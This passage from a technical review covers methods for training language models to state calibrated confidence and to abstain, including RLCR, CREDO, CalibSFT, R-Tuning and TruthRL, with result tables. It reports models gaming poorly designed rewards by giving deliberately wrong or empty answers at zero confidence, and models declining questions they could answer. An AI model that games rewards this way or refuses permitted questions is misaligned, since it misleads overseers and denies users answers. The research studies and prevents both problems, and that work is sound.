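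This definition suits long texts, which make many claims and have no single answer to assign a probability to. It also depends on the reader, since two people may take the same phrase to mean different probabilities.

Training has two steps. In the first, Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model combines them into one summary that states how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs credit a song to one band and 5% to another, the summary should express high confidence in the first band and mention the other as a possibility. Supervised fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the model to write confidence statements. At this stage, the stated confidence reflects agreement among samples, so it would be too high for errors that most samples repeat.

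The second step uses reinforcement learning with known answers. A reader receives the paragraph and a related question and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is

reward = log f(correct answer)

where f is the reader's probability for that answer. This is the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule. If the first diagnosis has a true probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, a note that leads the reader to these probabilities earns −0.67 on average. One that leads the reader to 0.99 and 0.01 earns −1.85. The model therefore gains from conveying the right degree of doubt, which LACIE's ordering doesn't require.

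In tests with people and with automated readers, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy using other researchers' methods, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, although the model was trained on only one set of ordinary questions and answers.

Band and colleagues based their reward on known answers rather than preferences. Other rewards of this kind apply proper scoring rules directly to a model's stated confidence.

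### Comparing the methods on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three ways of training the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Here, correct outputs received a reward of 1 and wrong ones received 0. All three used the same data from seven tests, including examples in which the model judged whether an answer was correct.

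On classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. On mathematics and trivia, it was a version of P(True) that used the options "Yes" and "No".

| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, average of seven tests | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
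| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best on all three measures. Compared with the starting model, GRPO and DPO both improved ECE, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC, so Xie and colleagues' conclusion that both methods degraded confidence is too strong. Almost all of DPO's drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average on the other six tests didn't change. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much these methods would harm a well-calibrated model.

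Xie and colleagues sorted each model's TriviaQA answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. Comparing these groups reveals the clearest difference between the methods, which averages hide. The table shows four of the groups for two of the trained models.

| TriviaQA answers, from least to most confident | Supervised fine-tuning: confidence | Supervised fine-tuning: accuracy | DPO: confidence | DPO: accuracy |
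|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group | 0.17 | 8% | 0.00 | 16% |
| Fourth group | 0.31 | 23% | 0.00 | 27% |
| Sixth group | 0.64 | 64% | 1.00 | 62% |
| Eighth group | 0.86 | 91% | 1.00 | 87% |

After DPO, the model's confidence in an answer was close to either 0% or 100%, although accuracy rose gradually from group to group. GRPO produced a similar pattern.

The training objectives explain the difference. Suppose 60% of a group of answers are correct, but the model cannot tell which ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the target verdict is "Yes" for 60% of them and "No" for the rest, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. In DPO, "Yes" is preferred to "No" in 60% of the pairs, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, so if the model started with even odds, the loss would be lowest at odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Training may stop well before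 this point, but it pushes the model towards it.

None of the preference pairs compared different degrees of confidence. For labels and verdicts, the chosen response was correct and the rejected one was wrong. For mathematics and trivia answers, the rejected response was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model only that a correct answer is better than no answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on ordinary preference pairs doesn't produce calibrated probabilities as a side effect. It provides little evidence about pairs designed to teach confidence, such as those in LACIE and CDPO, which improved both calibration and discrimination.

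Extreme probabilities also make thresholds hard to use. Xie and colleagues had a system look up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a user could choose how often the system looked up documents. At a threshold of 0.7, the system with the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every question.

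Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with GSM8K cut the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. They tested the repair only on the seven kinds of task used in the fine-tuning, so its effect on unfamiliar questions is unknown.

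*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to correct the confidence of a model that has had further training, using a pretrained model and no graded answers. On medical exam questions, the method cut the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. The pretrained model can be smaller and come from another developer. In one test, using Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

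## Which rewards make a model both accurate and calibrated?

Band and colleagues could reward honest confidence because they knew the right answers. Developers of reasoning models usually know them too, but use them only to check the model's final answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This correctness-only reward makes models better at mathematics and programming, but does not train their stated confidence, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

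Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the result on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model often had too little information. Correctness-only training raised accuracy on new questions from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers then asked the model for its confidence, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always stated 100% would get exactly these figures, and almost all of the stated values were between 90% and 100%.

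### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.3, a correct answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

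p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c = p, so an honest report maximizes the average reward, which is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For example, with honest reports, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 0.4 chance earns 0.16. Stating 100% for the first answer would reduce its average reward to 0.40.

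A proper scoring rule alone doesn't reward the model for being right. With only the Brier penalty, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and being certain to be wrong is much easier. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE but zero accuracy.

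Adding the correctness reward to a logarithmic score doesn't fully solve the problem. The expected reward for an honest report is then

p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A surely wrong answer given with confidence near 0 earns about 0. The model therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose, as it does whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

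Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a small game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report a confidence of 0. The model trained with RLCR predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. The game is a worst case because it was designed to keep the model unsure. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with RLCR (59.5% compared with 62.1%) and showed no sign of this behavior.

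### How well RLCR works

The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training and two other sources of confidence for the correctness-only model. These are the average probability of the tokens in its answer and a classifier that Damani and colleagues made by fine-tuning a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B on graded solutions. "Other tasks" is the average over six datasets that the training didn't use, including trivia, science and mathematics.

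| Trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
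| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. However, plain answer probability was slightly better at separating correct from incorrect HotpotQA answers (AUROC 0.72 vs. 0.69), and it requires no special training. Answer probability had an ECE of 0.36, but this was measured without correcting the probabilities, and a correction fitted to graded examples could probably reduce it a lot. RLCR's ranking advantage was clearest on the other tasks, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no alternative exceeded 0.60.

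An ECE of 0.21 on the other tasks is still high, and it is an average over test sets with very different results. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% of the questions right, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated only because it always stated high confidence.

RLCR's outputs contain a written analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, so the improvement might come from this extra reasoning. Damani and colleagues separated the effect of the analysis from that of the reward by adding the analysis to the correctness-only model and removing it from RLCR. With the analysis, the correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA. RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and needed fewer than half as many tokens. Most of the gain therefore comes from the reward.

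The results in mathematics were more mixed. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, and almost the same accuracy. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR closed this gap when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. However, accuracy on other subjects was 43.8% with this fine-tuning and 50.9% without it. The fine-tuned model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line warning in the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

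### Which rewards can a model game?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out in general which rewards encourage deliberate errors. They describe a reward as a pair of functions, where a correct answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). A model has no incentive to misreport its confidence or to give a worse answer on purpose if two conditions hold:

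f′(c) / (1 − c) = −g′(c) / c ≥ 0 for every c

f(0) ≥ g(0)

The first condition ensures that the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. As c rises, the reward f for a correct answer must rise and the reward g for a wrong one must fall, in the proportion that puts the maximum at c = p. The second condition removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With honest reporting, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), so an answer more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward as long as f is at least as large as g at every confidence. Since f rises and g falls, it is enough to check this at a confidence of 0.

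RLCR only just satisfies the second condition, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling its Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1 but leaves g(0) at 0. The expected reward for an honest report is then p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. The correctness-only reward can't be gamed either, but it satisfies the first condition only because f and g are constant, so the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

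Tan and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on several rewards to test whether models exploit such incentives. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Deliberate errors pay if p is below | Accuracy: easy | Accuracy: medium | Accuracy: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
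| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic, scaled down | 1 + 0.19 · ln c | 0.19 · ln(1 − c) | 0.01 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The two rewards that favor deliberate errors on many questions greatly reduced the model's accuracy, and the relative loss was largest on the hard questions. With the double penalty, accuracy dropped by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up where it is least likely to succeed. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last row shows that a logarithmic score is safe if its weight is small enough.

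Models don't always game a bad incentive. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both harmful rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on BigMath, another mathematics set, the double penalty did no visible harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues don't establish why the results differed.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that a safe reward will preserve accuracy in practice, because the conditions only describe which behavior earns the most reward, and training may not find that behavior. Tan and colleagues report that safe rewards gave largely similar accuracy to correctness-only training. The one clear exception was a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which satisfies both conditions but reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

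### Choosing the direction of the errors

Rewards that all encourage honesty can still differ in how they penalize a stated confidence that misses the true probability. With RLCR, stating a confidence 0.2 too high or too low reduces the average reward by 0.04. The hybrid reward is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true probability p is 0.7, stating 0.9 reduces the average reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 reduces it by 0.05, so a model that can't estimate p exactly does better to err on the low side.

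Tan and colleagues ordered eight safe rewards from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence, starting with the correctness-only reward, with RLCR in the middle and the hybrid last. Across three small models and four sets of questions, the trained models' errors generally followed this order. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to use the required format. A developer could use this order to choose a reward that makes a medical system cautious, for instance, but the hybrid lost accuracy on DeepMath, which suggests that extreme choices can reduce accuracy.

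### Averaging over users with different thresholds

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and penalizing errors by t / (1 − t), which leads to the same rewards. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, with a randomly chosen threshold and its penalty stated in each prompt. The model learned to abstain more, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold and declined questions even when errors carried no penalty.

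They then had the model state a confidence c with every answer and let a program release the answer only if c was at least t. They rescaled the payoffs so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1. Answering still pays exactly when p is above t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a correct answer with confidence c earns on average

c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²

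The first term covers the thresholds at which the program releases the answer, and the integral covers those at which it abstains. A wrong answer earns −c + (c − c²) = −c². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model to serve users whose tolerance for errors is unknown, weighting every threshold equally.

Other weights produce other rewards; for example, putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a reward similar to the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average of this kind plus one constant for correct answers and another for wrong answers, where the constant for correct answers is at least as large.

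Wu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They also tried taking confidence from the critic, a second network that the PPO algorithm already trains to predict the reward while the model writes. With a correctness reward, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

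| BeyondAIME | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Correctness only, critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 |
| RLCR's reward, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| GPT-5, stated confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |

The trained model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. But the critic did nearly as well and was better calibrated, without any reward for confidence. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier also nearly matched or beat RLCR on HotpotQA and in mathematics. So a model may not need a special reward to predict errors well on the kind of question used in training.

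The case for training stated confidence is stronger on unfamiliar questions, but the evidence is modest. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the reward reduced the calibration error of Wu and colleagues' model from 0.821 to 0.459, while the critic's error was 0.665. The critic had a slightly higher AUROC (0.734 compared with 0.704). Wu and colleagues note that their model's calibration error is on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so it was still far too confident.

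### Starting from a few habitual numbers

A well-designed reward may teach a model little, because in reinforcement learning a model learns only from outputs it generates. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, including wrong ones, so training could rarely reward low confidence on wrong answers.

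They express this as a formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards a particular number. If the model writes confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the push is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − average u)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for that value. Suppose that an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, it would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. The model therefore learns most slowly when it most needs to change.

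When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted probability among a few high confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the difficult test MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The same behavior may also explain why Damani and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after RLCR, than with Qwen2.5-7B.

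The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each training question, they sample 50 responses from the model and give each one a target confidence:

target = ½ · share of the 50 responses that are correct + ½ · y

If 60% of the responses are correct, each correct one gets a confidence target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate, while correct and wrong responses still have different targets. The method uses equal numbers of responses for every target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be 0 or 1. The model learns confidence values from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

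| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The figures are averages over eight mathematics tests and eight others. CalibSFT alone calibrated the model about as well as RLCR in mathematics and better elsewhere, but it made discrimination on the other tasks worse than before training. Adding RLCR as a second stage reversed that loss. The combination was also slightly more accurate than RLCR alone. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other methods that reward stated confidence, and CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all of them.

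### Computing the confidence instead of writing it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the written confidence number is itself a source of error. The model samples it at random, like any other text, which adds noise. If each answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the model randomly writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average confidence is right, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. The reward is also a weak training signal, because it scores only the number the model wrote and doesn't show whether a higher or lower one would have scored better.

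Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, H for high and L for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the software reads the probabilities of these tokens and computes

c = p(H) / (p(H) + p(L))

The confidence c resembles P(True), but training adjusts it directly. Since c is a smooth function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can reduce the squared difference between c and a target, as in supervised learning. The target is the average of the answer's own correctness and the success rate of the eight answers sampled for the same question. Reinforcement learning still trains the answers, and it gives more weight to those whose correctness differs most from c, such as confident mistakes.

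Fan and colleagues also recalculated the other models' confidence without retraining them, by averaging the numbers each model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. The table labels these results "averaged". All figures are means over three training runs.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Programming: accuracy | Programming: ECE | Programming: AUROC |
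|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, written | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Correctness only, averaged | 70.6% | 0.192 | 0.864 | 58.1% | 0.155 | 0.833 |
| RLCR, written | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| RLCR, averaged | 68.2% | 0.163 | 0.852 | 55.3% | 0.080 | 0.818 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO did best on every measure, although its lead over RLCR in ECE on programming is within the variation between runs. Averaging the numbers raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model above that of RLCR with written confidence. The correctness-only model's probabilities therefore contained much information about which answers were right, and sampling a single number lost part of it. Averaging hardly changed ECE in mathematics, so calibration still required training.

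Confidence that varies smoothly also makes selective prediction more flexible. On mathematics questions, RLCR's written confidence took only 15 different values, which allows 15 thresholds, while CREDO's took 372. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 98.6% right and RLCR got 95.2%.

The researchers tested parts of the method by removing them, with a single run for each. When they trained the two tokens only through the reward, ECE in mathematics rose from 0.094 to 0.262, so most of the improvement in calibration comes from the direct training. Without the extra weight on surprising outcomes, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1%. A simpler alternative is to train a small output head to predict whether a correctness-only model's answers are right. This also did well in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, but it did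 considerably worse than CREDO in programming.

CREDO and CalibSFT address different parts of the problem, and neither paper compares the two. CREDO's confidence isn't part of the text, so an application needs access to token probabilities and must display the number itself. With CalibSFT, the model still writes its confidence in the text, so it works in any chat interface once trained.

### Several claims or several answers

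A single confidence is not very informative for a long text that is only partly right. In *LoVeC* (2025), Tan and colleagues train a model to write a confidence for each sentence of a long factual answer. Each sentence receives a logarithmic score that depends on this confidence and on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. The training improved calibration and carried over to new sets of questions, including some with short answers. But a logarithmic score alone gives a false sentence with a confidence near 0 as high a reward as a true one with a confidence near 1, so it trains the confidence without encouraging the model to write true sentences.

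Wu and colleagues trained confidence for each step of a mathematical solution without grading the steps. They combined the steps' confidences into one number and applied RLCR's reward to the final answer. The drawback of multiplying the confidences is that ten steps at 80% give 11%, which may be right for the whole solution even if 80% is too high for most of the steps. Taking the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. On BeyondAIME, training with the lowest confidence raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.617 to 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication.

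Some questions call for several answers, for example when a patient's symptoms fit more than one disease. RLCR handles these cases poorly because it trains the model to give one answer. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to questions from unfamiliar sets, the confidences of contradictory answers often added up to more than 1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, therefore trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers after a single chain of reasoning, each with its own probability. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty:

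reward = Σ yᵢ − (1/3) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

They compared this model with one trained with ordinary RLCR and sampled three times. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that can have several plausible diagnoses, the new model's lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for the three samples, and took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. On short programming tasks, it wrote 1.38 correct programs out of three, compared with 0.89. Its first program was also correct more often (48% compared with 27%), but its first diagnosis was correct less often (43% compared with 55%). The new model may therefore suit a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to test for, but ordinary RLCR would be better for a user who reads only the first diagnosis.

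## Can a model be trained to say "I don't know"?

Developers can train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, instead of applying a threshold to its confidence. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning on examples of when to answer and when to say "I don't know". More recent work uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward for abstaining. Both methods can remove many errors, but they also make models decline questions they could have answered, and reinforcement learning can produce a model that declines everything.

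### Fine-tuning on refusals

The supervised method starts with a large set of questions whose answers are known. The model tries each one, and the developers mark the questions it gets wrong. They then fine-tune it to decline those questions and answer the rest.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each question once, then tried two kinds of training example based on the results. In the main version, they paired every question with its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In the other version, they replaced the correct answer with an expression such as "It is not known" for each question the model had got wrong.

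The table shows the replacement version for LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. ParaRel contains simple facts, such as a politician's citizenship. "Known" questions are those the original model answered correctly. The shares of known and unknown questions that the trained model declined to answer are derived from the paper's other figures.

| LLaMA 13B | ParaRel: trained topics | ParaRel: new topics | MMLU: trained subjects | MMLU: new subjects |
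|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 44% | 30% | 43% | 48% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 87% | 76% | 57% | 67% |
| Unknown questions declined | 84% | 86% | 68% | 65% |
| Known questions declined | 17% | 40% | 43% | 37% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy on all questions | 67% | 42% | 43% | 51% |

Accuracy on answered questions rose in every column, but outside the trained ParaRel topics the model declined more than a third of the questions it had known how to answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model knows. If each error loses 1 point, the model trained to refuse and the ordinarily fine-tuned model each score about 33 points per 100 questions on the trained ParaRel topics. On the new topics, the model trained to refuse scores 16 and the ordinarily fine-tuned model scores −16.

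The main version also declined 96% to 98% of questions that had no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives. The original model declined 5% to 28% of them, although its prompt allowed it to. These test sets contained no answerable questions, so some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse.

### How many known questions are lost?

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, compared several training methods on the same labels. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. By this standard, 45% of the test questions were known. Their "Idk" dataset paired each known question with a correct answer from the model and each unknown one with a fixed refusal.

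For DPO, they first fine-tuned the model on half the data, then built preference pairs from the other half. They ranked a correct answer above a refusal on known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer on unknown ones. They also used these pairs to train a reward model, which they used either to pick the best of ten samples or to guide PPO. Finally, they combined datasets with different standards for "known" and stated the desired level of caution in each prompt, so that users could adjust it later.

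| Llama-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA: unknown questions declined | TriviaQA: correct answers, of all questions | Natural Questions: unknown questions declined | Natural Questions: correct answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 54% | 37.4% | 55% | 19.8% |
| SFT | 84% | 28.6% | 72% | 15.9% |
| DPO | 70% | 39.3% | 61% | 20.9% |
| Best of ten | 74% | 38.4% | 63% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 74% | 35.9% | 56% | 23.1% |
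| SFT with adjustable caution | 88% | 27.4% | 76% | 15.4% |
| Known questions, for comparison | – | 45.1% | – | 24.7% |

After SFT, the model answered only 6% of the TriviaQA questions incorrectly, but it declined 43% of the questions it knew the answer to. With DPO, it lost far fewer correct answers but also declined fewer of the questions it didn't know. A likely reason is that SFT shows the model only good responses, whereas DPO's preference pairs also show that refusing a known question is a mistake. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used in training, the preference methods again gave more correct answers and fewer refusals than SFT.

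The strict standard for "known" also makes the model cautious, because a question it gets right nine times in ten becomes a training example for refusal. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the standard, the model answered more questions correctly and declined fewer unknown questions.

They also tried labels from a different model, Baichuan2-7B. Correct answers on TriviaQA then fell from 28.6% to 8.9% of all questions, and the model being trained declined to answer 81% of the questions it knew. They conclude that the labels must come from that model itself. But Baichuan's labels also contained more refusals, which would have made the trained model more cautious even if the labels had matched what it knew.

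### Why the labels go out of date

Even when "I don't know" labels come from the model being trained, they describe only what it could answer before training. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how fine-tuning changes this. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty. Among the MMLU questions where it had originally given the correct option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. Some of these increases may have been too small to change the answer, but where the answer became correct, the old "I don't know" label would teach the model to decline a question it can now answer.

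Their remedy is to do this trial run first and discard the refusal examples on which the model improves. From the rest, they choose those on which the model is least certain. This second step addresses another problem. Very similar questions often get opposite labels, so the model learns to decline both.

Labels can also come to overstate what a model can do. Yang and colleagues trained models to solve questions or delegate them, and found that fine-tuning can destroy much of a model's ability, so that it fails on questions still labelled solvable. Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it grades the current model's own answers.

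### A reward between right and wrong

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They train with GRPO, which turns the reward of each response in a group into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The table compares this ternary reward with a binary one that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It covers three possible groups of four responses, each with one abstention, and shows the abstention's advantage under each reward.

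| Other three responses in the group | Abstention's advantage, binary reward | Abstention's advantage, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| One correct, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Two correct, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |

With the binary reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage, and it has a negative one whenever another response is correct, so the model stops abstaining. With the ternary reward, training favors abstention when most attempts are wrong and discourages it when most are right, which matches the threshold of 0.5 implied by an error penalty of 1.

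Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows Llama's averages over the four sets. "R-Tuning" is their version of that method, which trains the model to decline a question if none of 256 sampled answers is correct.

| Llama 3.1 8B, share of all questions | No documents: correct | No documents: wrong | With documents: correct | With documents: wrong |
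|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

With documents, TruthRL produced 8 percentage points fewer correct answers than the binary reward, but 29 points fewer wrong ones. It declined 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. But on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, it gave more wrong answers than correct ones with both models, with and without documents, so it would have scored higher under its own reward by declining every question.

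Training with TruthRL did not make the model overly cautious in mathematics. It answered 84.6% of the math word problems in GSM8K correctly and declined to answer 2.7%, while the original model answered 83.0% correctly. The model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% and answered 2.4% correctly. Some of that drop in accuracy probably came from supervised fine-tuning itself, because fine-tuning on the CRAG reference answers alone reduced accuracy to 16.3%.

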